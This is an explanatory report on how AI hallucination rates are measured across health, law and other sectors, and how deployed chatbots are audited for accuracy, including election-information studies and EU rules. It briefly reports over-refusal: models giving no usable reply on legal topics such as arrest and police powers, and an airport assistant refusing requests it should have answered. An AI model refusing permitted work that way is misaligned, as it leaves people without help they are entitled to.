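Without search, Claude Opus 4.5 appears about half as likely to hallucinate in law as in medicine. Across all models, hallucination rates in the 15 configurations without search were 18 to 41 percentage points lower in law than in medicine.

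With search, Claude's rate is 3.8 points higher in law than in medicine, but the difference may be due to chance. It would be barely significant even if all the claims were independent, and errors probably cluster within conversations. GPT-5.2 still does better in law than in medicine with search, but the gap shrinks from about 41 points to 13. Both models are about a year old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products. But they show that changing one setting can remove most or all of an apparent difference between sectors.

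Search probably helped more in medicine because the answers were easier to find. Fan and colleagues based the medical questions on published guidelines, such as those from NICE, which issues guidance for England's health service. A model that can search has a good chance of finding the right document. American court opinions are harder to access, and the prompt for legal questions requires the exact page number, which many free copies don't show.

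### What differs besides the sector

The legal and medical questions also come from different kinds of material. Fan and colleagues took most of the legal ones from the dataset used in Magesh and colleagues' audit, choosing types that call for open-ended answers, and had a language model write 50 more from past California bar exams. One question is whether a witness may testify that a mechanic said, the night before an alleged assault, that he was going to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. The answer depends on a rule about statements of intention that is taught in any American law school course on evidence, so a model's training data probably includes many explanations of it.

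GPT-5-mini wrote the medical questions in the style of a written exam. One asks about the role of protein kinase inhibitors in cancer treatment, including their mechanisms and targets. A good answer contains many specific statements, and the model has to find a source for each one. The legal hallucination rates might be much higher if the questions were about county court rules, and the medical rates might be much lower if the questions were about flu symptoms.

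HALLUHARD also counts unsupported claims as hallucinations, though they may be true. Working from memory, a model could describe a drug correctly but cite a guideline that doesn't support the description. The 85.6% is therefore not the share of Claude's medical claims that were false. Some of the improvement with search may come from better citations for claims that were already true.

The choice of source can also affect this kind of rate. On research questions, search cut the share of claims with a faulty reference to about 7% for Claude and 6% for GPT-5.2. But the cited source failed to support 51.6% of GPT-5.2's claims, compared with 29.5% of Claude's. Fan and colleagues found that Claude cited encyclopedias more often, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, many of them PDFs that the models could not open. They think this explains the gap. A researcher might still prefer the model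 that cites the original paper.

The programming column measures the share of replies that contain a hallucination, so it can't be compared with the other three, which measure the share of claims that are hallucinated. With search, Claude's rate is 33.0% of claims in law and 29.0% of replies in programming. If each legal reply had five claims and they failed independently, about 86% of legal replies would contain at least one hallucination. That share could be as low as 33% if every claim in the affected replies failed. Claude's headline average of about 30% with search combines the three claim rates with the one reply rate.

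There is no fixed way to convert one unit into the other. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports results in both units for the same real conversations.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major incorrect claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 (main) | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |

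The rate over responses is 1.7 times the rate over claims for o3, but only 1.1 times for GPT-5 (thinking). If one company published the rate over claims for its health product and another published the rate over responses for its legal product, the legal product could look much worse because of that difference alone.

Model settings also affect hallucination rates. On HALLUHARD's legal questions, GPT-5.2 had a rate of 46.4% without reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. This 21-point range within one sector is wider than the 13-point gap between law and medicine that remained when the same model could search.

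One remedy is to report results separately for each way a model gets information. Google's FACTS suite does this with separate tests for answers from memory, from search and from supplied documents. A sector comparison would need the same division, since a law firm with its own database and a patient using a chatbot without search depend on different abilities of the model.

### Later turns and obscure facts

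The length of a conversation affects the hallucination rate, but not always in the same direction. Fan and colleagues found more hallucinations in later turns in law, research and medicine, and suggest that models build on their own earlier mistakes. On research questions, 19 of the 152 incorrect references in GPT-5.2's first replies appeared again later, compared with only 10 of 256 for Claude Opus 4.5.

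In programming, the hallucination rate fell as the conversation went on. Users tend to start with a broad request to build something and then ask about a particular function, which leaves the model less to invent. A test that stopped after the first reply would therefore show a lower rate for law, and a higher one for programming, than a test with three turns.

Language models have more trouble with obscure facts than with invented ones. Fan and colleagues tested this with 350 short questions on art, research, geography, history and science. In art and research, they used the same question templates for real but little-known items and for items they had made up. For example, they asked for the dimensions of a real artwork, *Surface 6* by Abir Karmakar, and which gallery represented a work by an artist who does not exist.

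The models were more likely to give "don't know" answers about the invented items and to guess about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the training data, where an obscure item leaves some trace, so a guess has a chance of being right, while an invented one usually leaves none. A medical test full of made-up drugs could therefore look easier than a legal test full of obscure real cases, even if the model had learned both subjects equally well.

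Fan and colleagues also concluded from these questions that hallucination does not seem to depend on the subject. This is only weak evidence against large differences between sectors. None of the five subjects is health or law, and each category had only 50 questions, so a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The geography, history and science questions were "extremely obscure or fabricated", so they don't cover the ordinary questions that most people ask.

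Research within single sectors suggests that accuracy depends heavily on how rare the topic is. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews studies of facts that seldom appear in training data. In medicine, models do well on common conditions but poorly on rare diseases. In one study it cites, open models failed to identify about 60% of rare diseases even when the prompt included the relevant signs and symptoms. In law, models can do well on bar exams but often hallucinate about local statutes, the procedural rules of lower courts and seldom-cited cases.

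Comparing a health test about common conditions with a legal test about lower-court procedure would mean comparing familiar facts with rare ones. A hospital or a law firm would learn very little about the other sector from the difference in hallucination rates.

### False premises in health, finance and law

False-premise questions allow a more direct comparison, because the same researchers wrote them for three sectors and had the replies marked in the same way. *AdversaRiskQA* (Szelestey, Snelders and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 questions on health, 100 on finance and 100 on law, half of them basic and half advanced. Each prompt confidently states a falsehood, usually beginning "As we know", and then asks a question. GPT-5-mini marked a reply correct if a reader would realize from it that the premise was false. Its marks matched those of human reviewers on 90–95% of a sample.

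The table shows how often the models corrected the premise. The averages cover GPT-5 and five smaller models with downloadable weights.

| Sector | Average, basic | Average, advanced | GPT-5, basic | GPT-5, advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 79.5% | 64.7% | 90% | 87% |
| Finance | 91.7% | 71.7% | 96% | 82% |
| Law | 70.0% | 76.0% | 94% | 92% |

On average, law was the worst sector for basic questions and the best for advanced ones. Szelestey and colleagues suggest that common myths about the law may have contaminated the training data, or that the advanced questions, which were more detailed, may have given the models clues. GPT-5 did not show this reversal. It answered 47 out of 50 law questions correctly at one level and 46 out of 50 at the other.

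The wording of the question may explain some of these differences. One basic law prompt combines the premise that police can demand identification from anyone without a reason with a question about who authorizes a search warrant. Five of the six models failed to correct the premise, perhaps because they could answer the question without it. The prompt also doesn't name a country, and police in some countries have a power close to the one described. By contrast, every model objected to a finance prompt that described cash as the least liquid asset, followed by a question about why advisers recommend keeping emergency savings in cash, which makes no sense if the premise is true.

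This explanation is incomplete, because all six models also corrected a false claim about the right to remain silent even though the question that followed was about how long a traffic stop can last. Still, a sector's score partly reflects how closely the writers tied each question to its premise.

Some of the premises are also debatable. No model objected to the statement that glucosamine, a joint supplement, has no effect on lifespan, and the benchmark counts this as six failures. The evidence that glucosamine lengthens life is far from conclusive, so failing to object is not clearly a mistake.

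Technical faults also affected the scores. Some replies were empty or repeated the prompt, and the table counts these as failures. When Szelestey and colleagues removed every question that had produced an unusable reply, the score of the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, on basic health questions rose from 64% to 94%. In law, many of the unusable replies seemed to come from safety restrictions on topics such as arrest and police powers. A legal test can therefore show a high failure rate because a model avoids the subject, not because it endorses the falsehood. The order of the sectors changed little after the removal, but the percentages suggest that only 28 advanced law questions remained.

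The effect of a false premise also depends on the measure. Szelestey and colleagues had Qwen3-30B answer the questions with and without the false statements, and scored the replies with a version of LongFact's combined measure of precision and recall. On basic law questions, the score rose from 68.7 to 82.7 when the prompt contained a falsehood. But the replies also became longer, averaging 8.1 facts instead of 6.4, and longer replies score higher on this measure up to a point. The higher score alone therefore doesn't show that misinformation makes models more reliable about law.

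### Does the best model depend on the sector?

AA-Omniscience, the benchmark of short questions answered from memory, has results for both health and law. Jackson and colleagues found that the leading models in its six domains came from three different companies in November 2025.

| Domain | Model with the highest Omniscience Index |
|---|---|
| Health | Grok 4 |
| Science, engineering and mathematics | Grok 4 |
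| Law | Claude 4.1 Opus |
| Software engineering | Claude 4.1 Opus |
| Humanities and social sciences | Claude 4.1 Opus |
| Business | GPT-5.1 |

A smaller model, Grok 4 Fast, came seventh in science, engineering and mathematics but only sixteenth overall. Jackson and colleagues sensibly conclude that buyers should look at results for their own field. All of these models are now well behind the best, so the particular winners no longer matter.

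These results are consistent with Fan and colleagues' finding that the subject makes little difference. Suppose one model has an error rate of 10% in health and 20% in law, and another has 20% in health and 10% in law. Both sectors average 15%, so neither is harder on average, but a hospital should choose the first model and a law firm the second.

The results also don't show whether models hallucinate more in health or in law. Jackson and colleagues publish the scores for each domain on a scale that runs from the worst model in that domain to the best, so a model at the top of the scale for law could still have a lower index in law than a model in the middle of the scale for health has in health. Their results page still used this scale in September 2026.

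Even the unscaled scores would be hard to interpret. The questions had to be difficult for leading models, so the error rate in each domain depends partly on how strictly the question-writing program filtered them. Jackson and colleagues also excluded questions that relied on a particular source, except in fields such as law, where experts need to know specific provisions. A question about a numbered section of an act may be harder to answer from memory than one about the anatomy of the pelvis, and this would look like a difference between sectors.

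A domain can also contain very different subjects. Artificial Analysis (2025) lists 89 sub-topics across the six domains, an average of about 67 questions each. Outside researchers can't easily investigate further, because the company released only 600 of the 6,000 questions. Jackson and colleagues warn that this sample is too small for reliable results by domain.

### Reweighting to one mix of questions

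If two tests differ mainly in their mix of questions, testers can adjust for that difference. Similarly, when epidemiologists compare death rates in a retirement town and a university town, they work out what each town's rate would be if both had the same mix of ages.

For hallucination rates, the adjusted rate is the sum, over all question types, of

share of that type in the common mix × error rate on that type.

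A hypothetical model gets 5% of look-up questions and 40% of niche questions wrong in both health and law. The health test consists mostly of look-up questions and the law test mostly of niche ones.

| | Health test | Law test |
|---|---|---|
| Share of look-up questions | 80% | 20% |
| Share of niche questions | 20% | 80% |
| Reported error rate | 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% = 12% | 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 40% = 33% |
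| Rate with half of each type | 22.5% | 22.5% |

The law rate is almost three times the health rate, but the entire gap comes from the tests' different mixes of question types. Such a difference can even hide an advantage in law. If the model's error rates in law were 4% on look-up questions and 35% on niche ones, it would be more reliable in law than in health on both types, but its overall error rate would still be 29% on the law test and 12% on the health test.

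In this example, the adjustment gives a clear answer because neither sector is harder on either type of question. Real results can be less clear. The next table applies the method to the average scores from *AdversaRiskQA*. It shows, for three mixes of basic and advanced questions, the share of false premises that the models failed to correct.

| Sector | 80% basic | 50% basic | 20% basic |
|---|---|---|---|
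| Health | 23% | 28% | 32% |
| Finance | 12% | 18% | 24% |
| Law | 29% | 27% | 25% |

Law has a higher hallucination rate than health when more than about 54% of the questions are basic, and a lower rate when fewer are. Reweighting therefore can't show which sector is worse in general here, because the mix of questions depends on who is asking. Members of the public probably ask a larger share of basic questions than professionals do, so the first column might suit a public chatbot and the last a specialist product. The choice of mix should be based on a sample of real questions, which usually only the company running the product has.

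The method also requires question types that mean the same thing in every sector. This is difficult because whether a question is niche depends on what a model has learned. Fan and colleagues sorted their research questions by how often other papers had cited the source, with 5 to 30 citations for niche papers and more than 1,000 for well-known ones. Court decisions have citation counts too, but nobody counts citations to a drug dose. Testers could instead estimate how often each fact appears on the web, although that would be only a rough guide to a model's training data.

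A test also needs enough questions of each type. If the health test in the example had 200 questions, only 40 would be niche, and the 40% error rate on them would have a margin of error of about 15 points. Giving those 40 questions half the total weight would roughly double the margin on the overall rate, from about 4 points to 8. Reweighting is impossible if the test has no niche questions.

Reweighting can't correct for differences in what testers count. If one test counts unsupported claims and another counts false ones, or one reports the share of replies with errors and another the share of claims, their rates still won't be comparable after reweighting. Reweighting also can't correct for a grader that is stricter in medicine than in law, or make a wrong page number as serious as a wrong dose. Testers have to decide how to handle these differences before they run the tests.

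HALLUHARD, a careful benchmark, draws half its research questions from niche papers and half from well-known ones, but it doesn't label its legal and medical questions in the same way. The gap between its hallucination rates of 44.8% in law and 85.6% in medicine might shrink if both sets had the same share of obscure material, but the published rates aren't enough to tell. If testers labeled every question by rarity and form and published the result for each one, anyone could recalculate the rates for the mix of questions they expect to ask.

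## How is a deployed product audited?

Each choice testers make in an audit can change the result. Three tests of AI answers to American voters' questions in 2026 found that 0%, 12% and 14% of the answers were wrong or outdated. The testers chose different questions, products and scoring rules.

A thorough audit has ten steps:

1. Define the product and its users.
2. Sample questions from real use.
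3. Write the reference answers and the scoring rule in advance.
4. Choose the access route and settings.
5. Ask each question several times.
6. Have two experts grade each answer without knowing which product gave it, and a third settle disputes.
7. Record how severe each error is.
8. Let the vendor respond.
9. Publish the questions and answers.
10. Test again after updates.

### The product, its users and their questions

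A name such as "Gemini" can refer to a free chatbot, a paid one or a model that other companies build into their own software. These can answer differently, so the auditor has to state which one the results describe. The product's users determine what to ask and which mistakes are dangerous. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) tested ChatGPT without logging in and the AI summaries above Google's search results, because voters are most likely to come across these two products. About 44% of American adults use ChatGPT and 60% read the summaries.

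The best test questions are a random sample of what people have asked the product, with personal details removed, because topics then appear in the test about as often as users ask about them. Usually only the vendor has these questions, so outside auditors need a substitute. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a test of seven products done for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. The testers copied popular searches word for word from the suggestions Google shows as people type. These searches show what people look up, but people may ask a chatbot longer and more personal questions.

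The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organization, consulted current and former election officials for its study of six models, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026). The researchers wrote 15 ordinary questions for each of ten states. Seven were the same for every state, and eight covered the state's own procedures or recent changes. They also wrote five leading questions per state based on false or disputed claims. They picked the states partly because the rules had changed or were in dispute, so the results describe difficult conditions and not the country as a whole.

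| | States United, second round | de la Fuente and colleagues | Gardner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of answers | January–February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
| Products | ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries | Six companies' default free models | Seven chatbots and search products |
| Questions | Standard questions in three states | 15 per state in ten states, over half specific to the state | Popular Google searches |
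| Wrong or outdated answers | 0% | 12% in English | 13.9% on voting logistics |

The worse results later in the year are more likely due to the choice of questions than to a decline in the products. The date of a general election is on thousands of websites, but a state's new rule on mail ballots may be on only a few.

### Fixing the answers and the scoring rule

Before marking the replies, de la Fuente and colleagues used official sources to write a full answer to each ordinary question, including deadlines, exceptions and pending changes in the law. Graders can then notice omissions as well as errors. Magesh and colleagues registered their questions before testing, which keeps an auditor from dropping inconvenient ones.

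Experts should help with an audit from the beginning. Norman and colleagues concluded from their own work on medical and voting questions that when experts join late, the measured hallucination rates have little practical use. For instance, a researcher without medical training may write a question that no doctor could answer without examining the patient.

The scoring rule must also cover incomplete answers. States United marked a reply inaccurate only if a checkable claim in it was wrong. ChatGPT left declared candidates out of 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor, but its error rate was still zero because States United reported omissions separately. An auditor who chose between these two measures after seeing the results could make the same product look very good or very bad.

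Testers also need a rule for counting refusals. In the test that Gardner describes, 32% of the Spanish voting questions got a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. If testers divide wrong answers by all questions, those extra refusals can make a product look more accurate in Spanish.

### Does the developer interface give the same answers?

Software can send thousands of questions to a model through an API, the interface that companies provide for developers to build on their models. This is much faster than typing into a web page, but the company's own website may add standing instructions, filters and links that the API lacks. Claude's app, for example, shows a banner on election questions that directs users to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voting service. A test through the API would miss the banner because it is separate from the text that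 the model writes.

In a test for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, Claude gave a wrong or outdated answer to one in three voting questions, Copilot to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (November 2026), Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, so some of Claude's safeguards might have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the web interface.

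If the results were comparable, the access route explains little of Claude's high error rate. Anthropic's objection was still reasonable, because the voters the test was meant to protect use the app or the website. An auditor can avoid this dispute by putting the same questions through both routes on the same days and counting the questions answered wrongly through only one of them. If 20 of 200 questions are answered wrongly only through the developer interface and 18 only on the website, the route hardly matters, but it does matter if the counts are 40 and 10.

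AI companies made the same objection in 2024, and a follow-up test partly supported it. PBS quoted a Meta spokesman who called one set of findings "meaningless" because people normally use a chatbot, not a developer interface. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* describes how the journalists who produced the findings then tried six of their questions on consumer chatbots. Through the developer interface, GPT-4 had answered that a voter could wear a MAGA hat to the polls in Texas. ChatGPT's website correctly answered that Texas bans clothing that promotes a candidate near a polling place.

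That comparison cannot show how much the website's safeguards helped, because more than the access route changed. The website ran ChatGPT 3.5 instead of GPT-4, and Proof News had sent the companies the questions a month earlier, which gave them time to correct the answers.

The main reason to use the developer interface is that it saves labor. De la Fuente and colleagues collected 2,400 replies, 2,000 of them with software. Meta offered no comparable interface, so analysts entered the other 400 prompts by hand, and the researchers warn against comparing Meta's results directly with the rest. A sensible compromise is to run every question through the developer interface, repeat a random sample on the website, and report both sets of results.

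The settings used in an audit can also affect its results. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* lists subscription tier, location, language and earlier conversations among the things that can change a reply. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's study, 71% of English replies were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of Spanish ones.

Auditors should also record whether the product searched the web for each answer, though searching doesn't guarantee a good answer. When Anthropic tested more than 600 prompts about the midterm elections, Opus 4.7 searched 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 searched 95%. The company took this as evidence that users consistently get up-to-date information. In June, however, Sonnet 4.6 answered only 64% of de la Fuente and colleagues' English questions accurately and completely, with web search available. Those questions were different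 and went through the developer interface, so the two results don't contradict each other, but the share of accurate and complete answers is closer to what a voter needs to know.

### Why ask the same question again?

Full Fact questioned chatbots daily and found that a chatbot's answer can change when a question is repeated. If a chatbot gets a registration deadline wrong one time in five, a tester who asks once has a 20% chance of catching the error. Asking five times raises the chance to 67%, and ten times to 89%. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue asked each question once, so it describes the differences between models as only indicative.

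Auditors who ask each question several times should report the results for each question as well as the overall error rate, because different problems can produce the same overall rate. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions five times each and gets 10% of the 500 answers wrong. It might get the same 10 questions wrong every time, in which case the developer could probably find and fix the cause. Or it might get 50 questions wrong once each, in which case it is unreliable on half the questions, and asking each question only once would probably miss most of them.

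Repeating questions can't make up for having too few of them. An auditor who asks ten questions 100 times each will learn very little about the product beyond how it answers those ten.

### How many answers are enough?

The same problem affects claims from a single conversation. If a model misreads a question, several of its claims are likely to be wrong together, so checking all of them adds less information than checking the same number of unrelated claims. Survey statisticians deal with this by calculating an effective sample size:

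effective sample = *n* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*],

where *n* is the total number of claims, *m* is the number from each conversation and *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between claims in the same conversation. A correlation of 0 means that errors are no more alike within a conversation than between conversations. A correlation of 1 means that every claim in a conversation is right or every claim is wrong.

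Suppose an auditor checks 15 claims from each of 100 conversations, the most that HALLUHARD's design allows in one subject, and *ρ* is 0.2. The divisor is 1 + 14 × 0.2 = 3.8, so the 1,500 claims carry only as much information as about 395 independent ones. If 30% of the claims are wrong, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 395) = 4.5 percentage points.

An auditor who treated the 1,500 claims as independent would report a margin of error of 2.3 points. A product with a rate of 30% might then look clearly worse than one with 26%, even though chance could easily explain the gap.

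| Conversations | Claims from each | Claims checked | Effective sample | Margin around 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 9.0 points |
| 100 | 15 | 1,500 | 395 | 4.5 points |
| 300 | 5 | 1,500 | 833 | 3.1 points |
| 1,500 | 1 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 2.3 points |

Checking the same number of claims across more conversations therefore gives a more precise rate. With 100 conversations and a correlation of 0.2, the effective sample can't exceed 500 and the margin can't fall below 4 points, however many claims the graders check. The 0.2 is an assumption. An auditor would estimate the correlation from a small trial or, more simply, calculate the margin from the differences between whole conversations.

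Small samples also limit comparisons between products. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's study, GPT-5.5 answered 89% of 150 English questions accurately and completely, and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 84%. If the answers are independent, the 5-point difference has a margin of error of about 8 points, so it doesn't show which model is better. Grok 4.3 scored 66%, too far below GPT-5.5 for chance to be a likely explanation.

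Rare errors are harder to detect. Suppose an auditor reads 300 independent answers from a medical chatbot and finds no severe error. If the true error rate were 1%, the probability of this result would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. The audit therefore can't rule out a rate just under 1% with the usual 95% confidence. At that rate, a chatbot that answers 10,000 questions a day would make almost 100 severe errors daily.

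If an auditor finds no errors in *n* independent answers, the upper limit on the true error rate is approximately 3 ÷ *n*. To show that severe errors occur in fewer than one answer in 1,000, the auditor would need about 3,000 answers with no severe errors.

In States United's second round, for example, the researchers found no factual error in 402 replies, which would put the upper limit on the error rate at about 0.7% if the replies were independent. But at least 79 were bare lists of links, with no sentences that could be wrong. The replies also answered only about 34 different questions. If a product tends to get a given question right every time or wrong every time, the limit depends more on the number of questions than on the number of replies, and is closer to 8%. The true limit is probably between the two.

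An auditor can learn more about severe errors by testing the kinds of questions where they are likely. Suppose 10% of the questions to a pharmacy chatbot concern drug interactions. A random sample of 300 would contain about 30 of these, and if the auditor found no severe errors among them, the true rate on such questions could still be nearly 10%. Finding none in 300 questions about interactions would lower that limit to 1%. The auditor should report the result for these questions separately, because mixing them into the overall average would make the product look worse than it is.

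### Grading the answers

Two experts should mark each answer separately, without seeing the product's name, so that the company's reputation doesn't influence them. Their disagreements show where the scoring rule is unclear. A third expert then decides the disputed cases, because if the first two settled them by discussion, the more senior or more stubborn one might usually win. The auditor should publish how often the first two agreed before the third expert's decisions, since low agreement makes the product's measured accuracy less certain.

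Double marking takes a lot of work, so de la Fuente and colleagues used a less laborious method for the 1,800 replies to ordinary questions. A language model compared each reply with the reference answer and flagged possible faults, seven analysts assigned the marks, and analysts then rechecked a sample of 300. Analysts may look hardest at what the model flagged and pass errors that it missed. For the leading questions, a language model assigned the marks, and analysts checked 5% of them.

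They also rechecked the 300 replies where the English and Spanish marks differed most, to see whether the gap between the languages was real. This check can catch marking errors that exaggerated the gap but not those that hid one, so the corrected gap may be slightly too small. A random sample would have caught both kinds.

An audit should record how severe an error is separately from its type. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's scale has four codes: accurate, incomplete, outdated and inaccurate. The institute reports that 12% of English replies, those coded outdated or inaccurate, could meaningfully mislead voters and affect their ability to vote. Another 16% were incomplete, but the scale defines an incomplete reply as one that could lead a voter who followed it to miss a deadline, have a ballot rejected or be turned away. By that definition, the share of replies that could cause someone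 to lose their vote is closer to 29% than to 12%.

Innovating for the Public Good reports severity separately from the error rate. In its test, 13.9% of answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could make someone miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Auditors of a medical or legal product could report the same two measures, with consequences suited to the subject.

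### The vendor's reply

Before publishing, the auditor should send the vendor its product's wrong answers, with the evidence against them, and set a deadline for a reply. The vendor may be able to show that a reference answer is mistaken or that the test used an old version or a wrong setting. Such errors are much easier to correct before publication, because afterwards each side has a reason to defend its position, as Thomson Reuters and the Stanford researchers did over Westlaw.

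The vendor should not be able to withdraw after seeing its score, as companies could in Vals AI's legal study, because withdrawals would bias the published results toward products that did well. Printing the vendor's reply next to the score is fairer. The auditor should also withhold some questions from the vendor at this stage. A company that has seen every question can correct those particular answers, and a retest with the same questions, like the one by Proof News, will then show an improvement even if the product is no more reliable.

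### Publishing the questions or keeping them secret

Publishing a test lets other people find mistakes in it. Saab and colleagues, for example, could find the faulty questions in MedQA only because the questions are public. Norman and colleagues argue that researchers should publish the questions, the code and the scores, partly so that developers can run the test themselves and experts anywhere can improve it.

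But published questions gradually become less useful as a test because models learn the answers in training, a problem known as contamination. A chatbot with web search can also find the answers online during the test.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue published all of its questions in English and Spanish in September 2026, and gives researchers the replies and marks on request. This gave companies several weeks to correct their chatbots' answers before the election. That was good for voters and probably more important than protecting the test, though the questions can no longer test how a chatbot handles something its developer has not seen. NewsGuard publishes less, but gives researchers examples of its prompts on request.

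A common solution is to divide the questions at random into a public part, which outsiders can use to judge the quality of the test, and a private part, which is used for the score. Comparing results on the two parts also reveals contamination. If a product answers 90% of 200 public questions correctly and 80% of 200 private ones, the gap is 10 points with a margin of error of about 7, which suggests that the model has learned the public questions.

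Keeping a test private also has weaknesses. Nobody outside can check the reference answers, so the auditor should let independent experts inspect them in confidence. The questions don't stay entirely private either, because the vendor's computers receive them during the test. A vendor can also exploit a private test by entering many times and publishing its best result. Norman and colleagues recall a research team that claimed a large advance in 2015 after submitting 200 models to one public contest, more than all the other entrants combined. An auditor should limit the number of attempts or publish the result of every one.

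The auditor can avoid much of this by writing new questions for each round. The auditor then publishes the old set with its answers, so that outsiders can check the work after a delay. This suits voting and news, where the facts keep changing anyway. In medicine and law it costs far more, because experts have to write and review each new set.

New questions may be easier or harder than the old ones, which would look like a change in the product. The auditor can measure the difference in difficulty by asking some of the old questions again with the new ones, as long as they have stayed private. For most audits, it seems best to publish a sample of the questions immediately, keep the rest private for one more round and then release them.

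### Testing again

An audit describes a product on particular dates, and companies can change their products without telling anyone. This happened in the middle of a study by States United. In late January 2026, Google's AI summaries of election questions averaged 224.5 words, and 55.6% of them mentioned the state's official election website. From about February 2, Google often showed only a list of links under a nine-word heading, and none of these replies mentioned the official site in words.

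The change also spoiled a comparison. The researchers wanted to know whether Google answers differently for someone who has browsed sites that question American elections. They collected all 79 replies for that account after the change, when every reply was a list of links, so they couldn't separate the effect of the browsing history from that of the new format. They could at least see the problem because every answer was dated. Alternating between the two accounts each day would have prevented it.

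Metaxa and Engler (2026) argue in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* that monitoring should continue so that the public and policymakers can understand how AI affects politics and have a say in it. A new model is a reason to retest, and so is a new law or guideline.

Detecting an improvement takes a larger sample than many audits have. If a product's error rate falls from 14% to 10%, an auditor needs about 1,000 independent answers in each round to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Asking the same private questions in both rounds reduces that number, because differences in question difficulty cancel out.

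### Singapore's pilot with whole applications

Most of these examples concern public chatbots, which anyone can test. A hospital's or bank's own application is harder for outsiders to test, and its faults may come from its database, search system or instructions as well as from the language model. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, which began in February 2025, was an attempt to test such applications from end to end. It paired 17 organizations that had built or adopted an application with 16 specialist testing firms (AI Verify Foundation, 2025). The AI Verify Foundation is a nonprofit subsidiary of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government agency.

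Each application had to be in use or intended for use, and testers from outside the organization had to examine the whole application, not just its model. Most participants wanted to test for inaccurate or incomplete output. Only five of the 17 tests used a ready-made benchmark, mostly for general risks such as offensive content. No public benchmark could test whether an application answered correctly from a company's internal documents, so testers wrote their own questions, used past records or had a language model generate unusual cases.

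One of the more thorough audits tested Changi General Hospital's software for summarizing medical reports. According to a case study from AI Verify Foundation (2025), medical experts first identified the correct facts and recommendation for past cases. Testers then checked the key facts in each summary and the final recommendation separately against the experts' answers. Scoring only the recommendation would have missed cases where the software got a fact wrong but still reached the right conclusion.

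Other participants measured faults that a plain error rate leaves out. Standard Chartered checked how similar the drafts from its program for writing emails to wealthy clients were when the program received the same information twice. Changi Airport measured how many of the requests its assistant refused were ones it should have answered. In a weaker design, a language model wrote questions for a road-safety chatbot from the same document the chatbot used. Such questions can test whether the chatbot reads the document correctly, but not whether the document leaves anything out.

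Another case study from AI Verify Foundation (2025) describes practical obstacles in testing a health assistant for the Singapore company Synapxe. The testing firm found that fixed sets of questions did not capture how the application behaved in use. Unstable connections to the application could also make the tests harder to run on a large scale.

The pilot does not show how accurate the 17 applications were, because the organizers did not ask to see the results. This probably made companies more willing to take part, but nobody outside the pilot can judge whether the tests found the important errors or whether a vendor chose an easy risk to test. The pilot shows that outside firms can test working applications in hospitals and banks, but it did not publish the questions, answers and error counts that a patient or client would need to rely on the outcome.

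IMDA used the experience to write voluntary guidelines, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). They recommend testing the application's output as a user would see it, then testing separate parts, such as the search system, to find the cause of a failure. An outside auditor can usually test only the output without the vendor's help. IMDA leaves each organization to choose its own pass mark, reasoning that a tool for medical diagnosis needs to be more accurate than one for general customer questions.

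## What do standards bodies and regulators ask for?

As of December 2026, no standards body or regulator appears to have set a general pass mark for the factual accuracy of language models in health, law or news. The European Union will require "appropriate" accuracy from some medical and judicial products, but not before December 2027. Most guidance on how to test is voluntary, and much of it is still in draft. Courts hold lawyers responsible for what they file, whichever tool wrote it. No law seems to require anyone to test a chatbot's answers about the news.

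### The EU's accuracy requirement

Most requirements of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, apply to systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, requires these systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must declare the level of accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use. The Commission must encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, but the article specifies no metric or minimum score.

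Without a fixed metric, two providers can both report truthfully and still mislead a buyer. Model A, from the earlier example, got 60 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong, while Model B got 50 right and 10 wrong. If A's provider declares accuracy over attempted answers and B's provider declares it over all questions, A appears more accurate, at 67% to 50%. If they swap methods, B appears more accurate, at 83% to 60%.

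*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) tries to bridge a similar gap between legal terms and machine-learning research in other parts of Article 15. One aim is to inform the benchmarks that the Commission is supposed to encourage.

Article 15 was due to apply to many high-risk systems in August 2026, but in July of that year an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 15* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and August 2, 2028 for products under the safety laws listed in Annex I. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says that Annex III systems already on the market by the first date are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them later. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

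The Act reaches only some of the products that answer health and legal questions:

- **Health.** AI medical devices that need an outside conformity check are high-risk, and so are systems that triage emergency patients.
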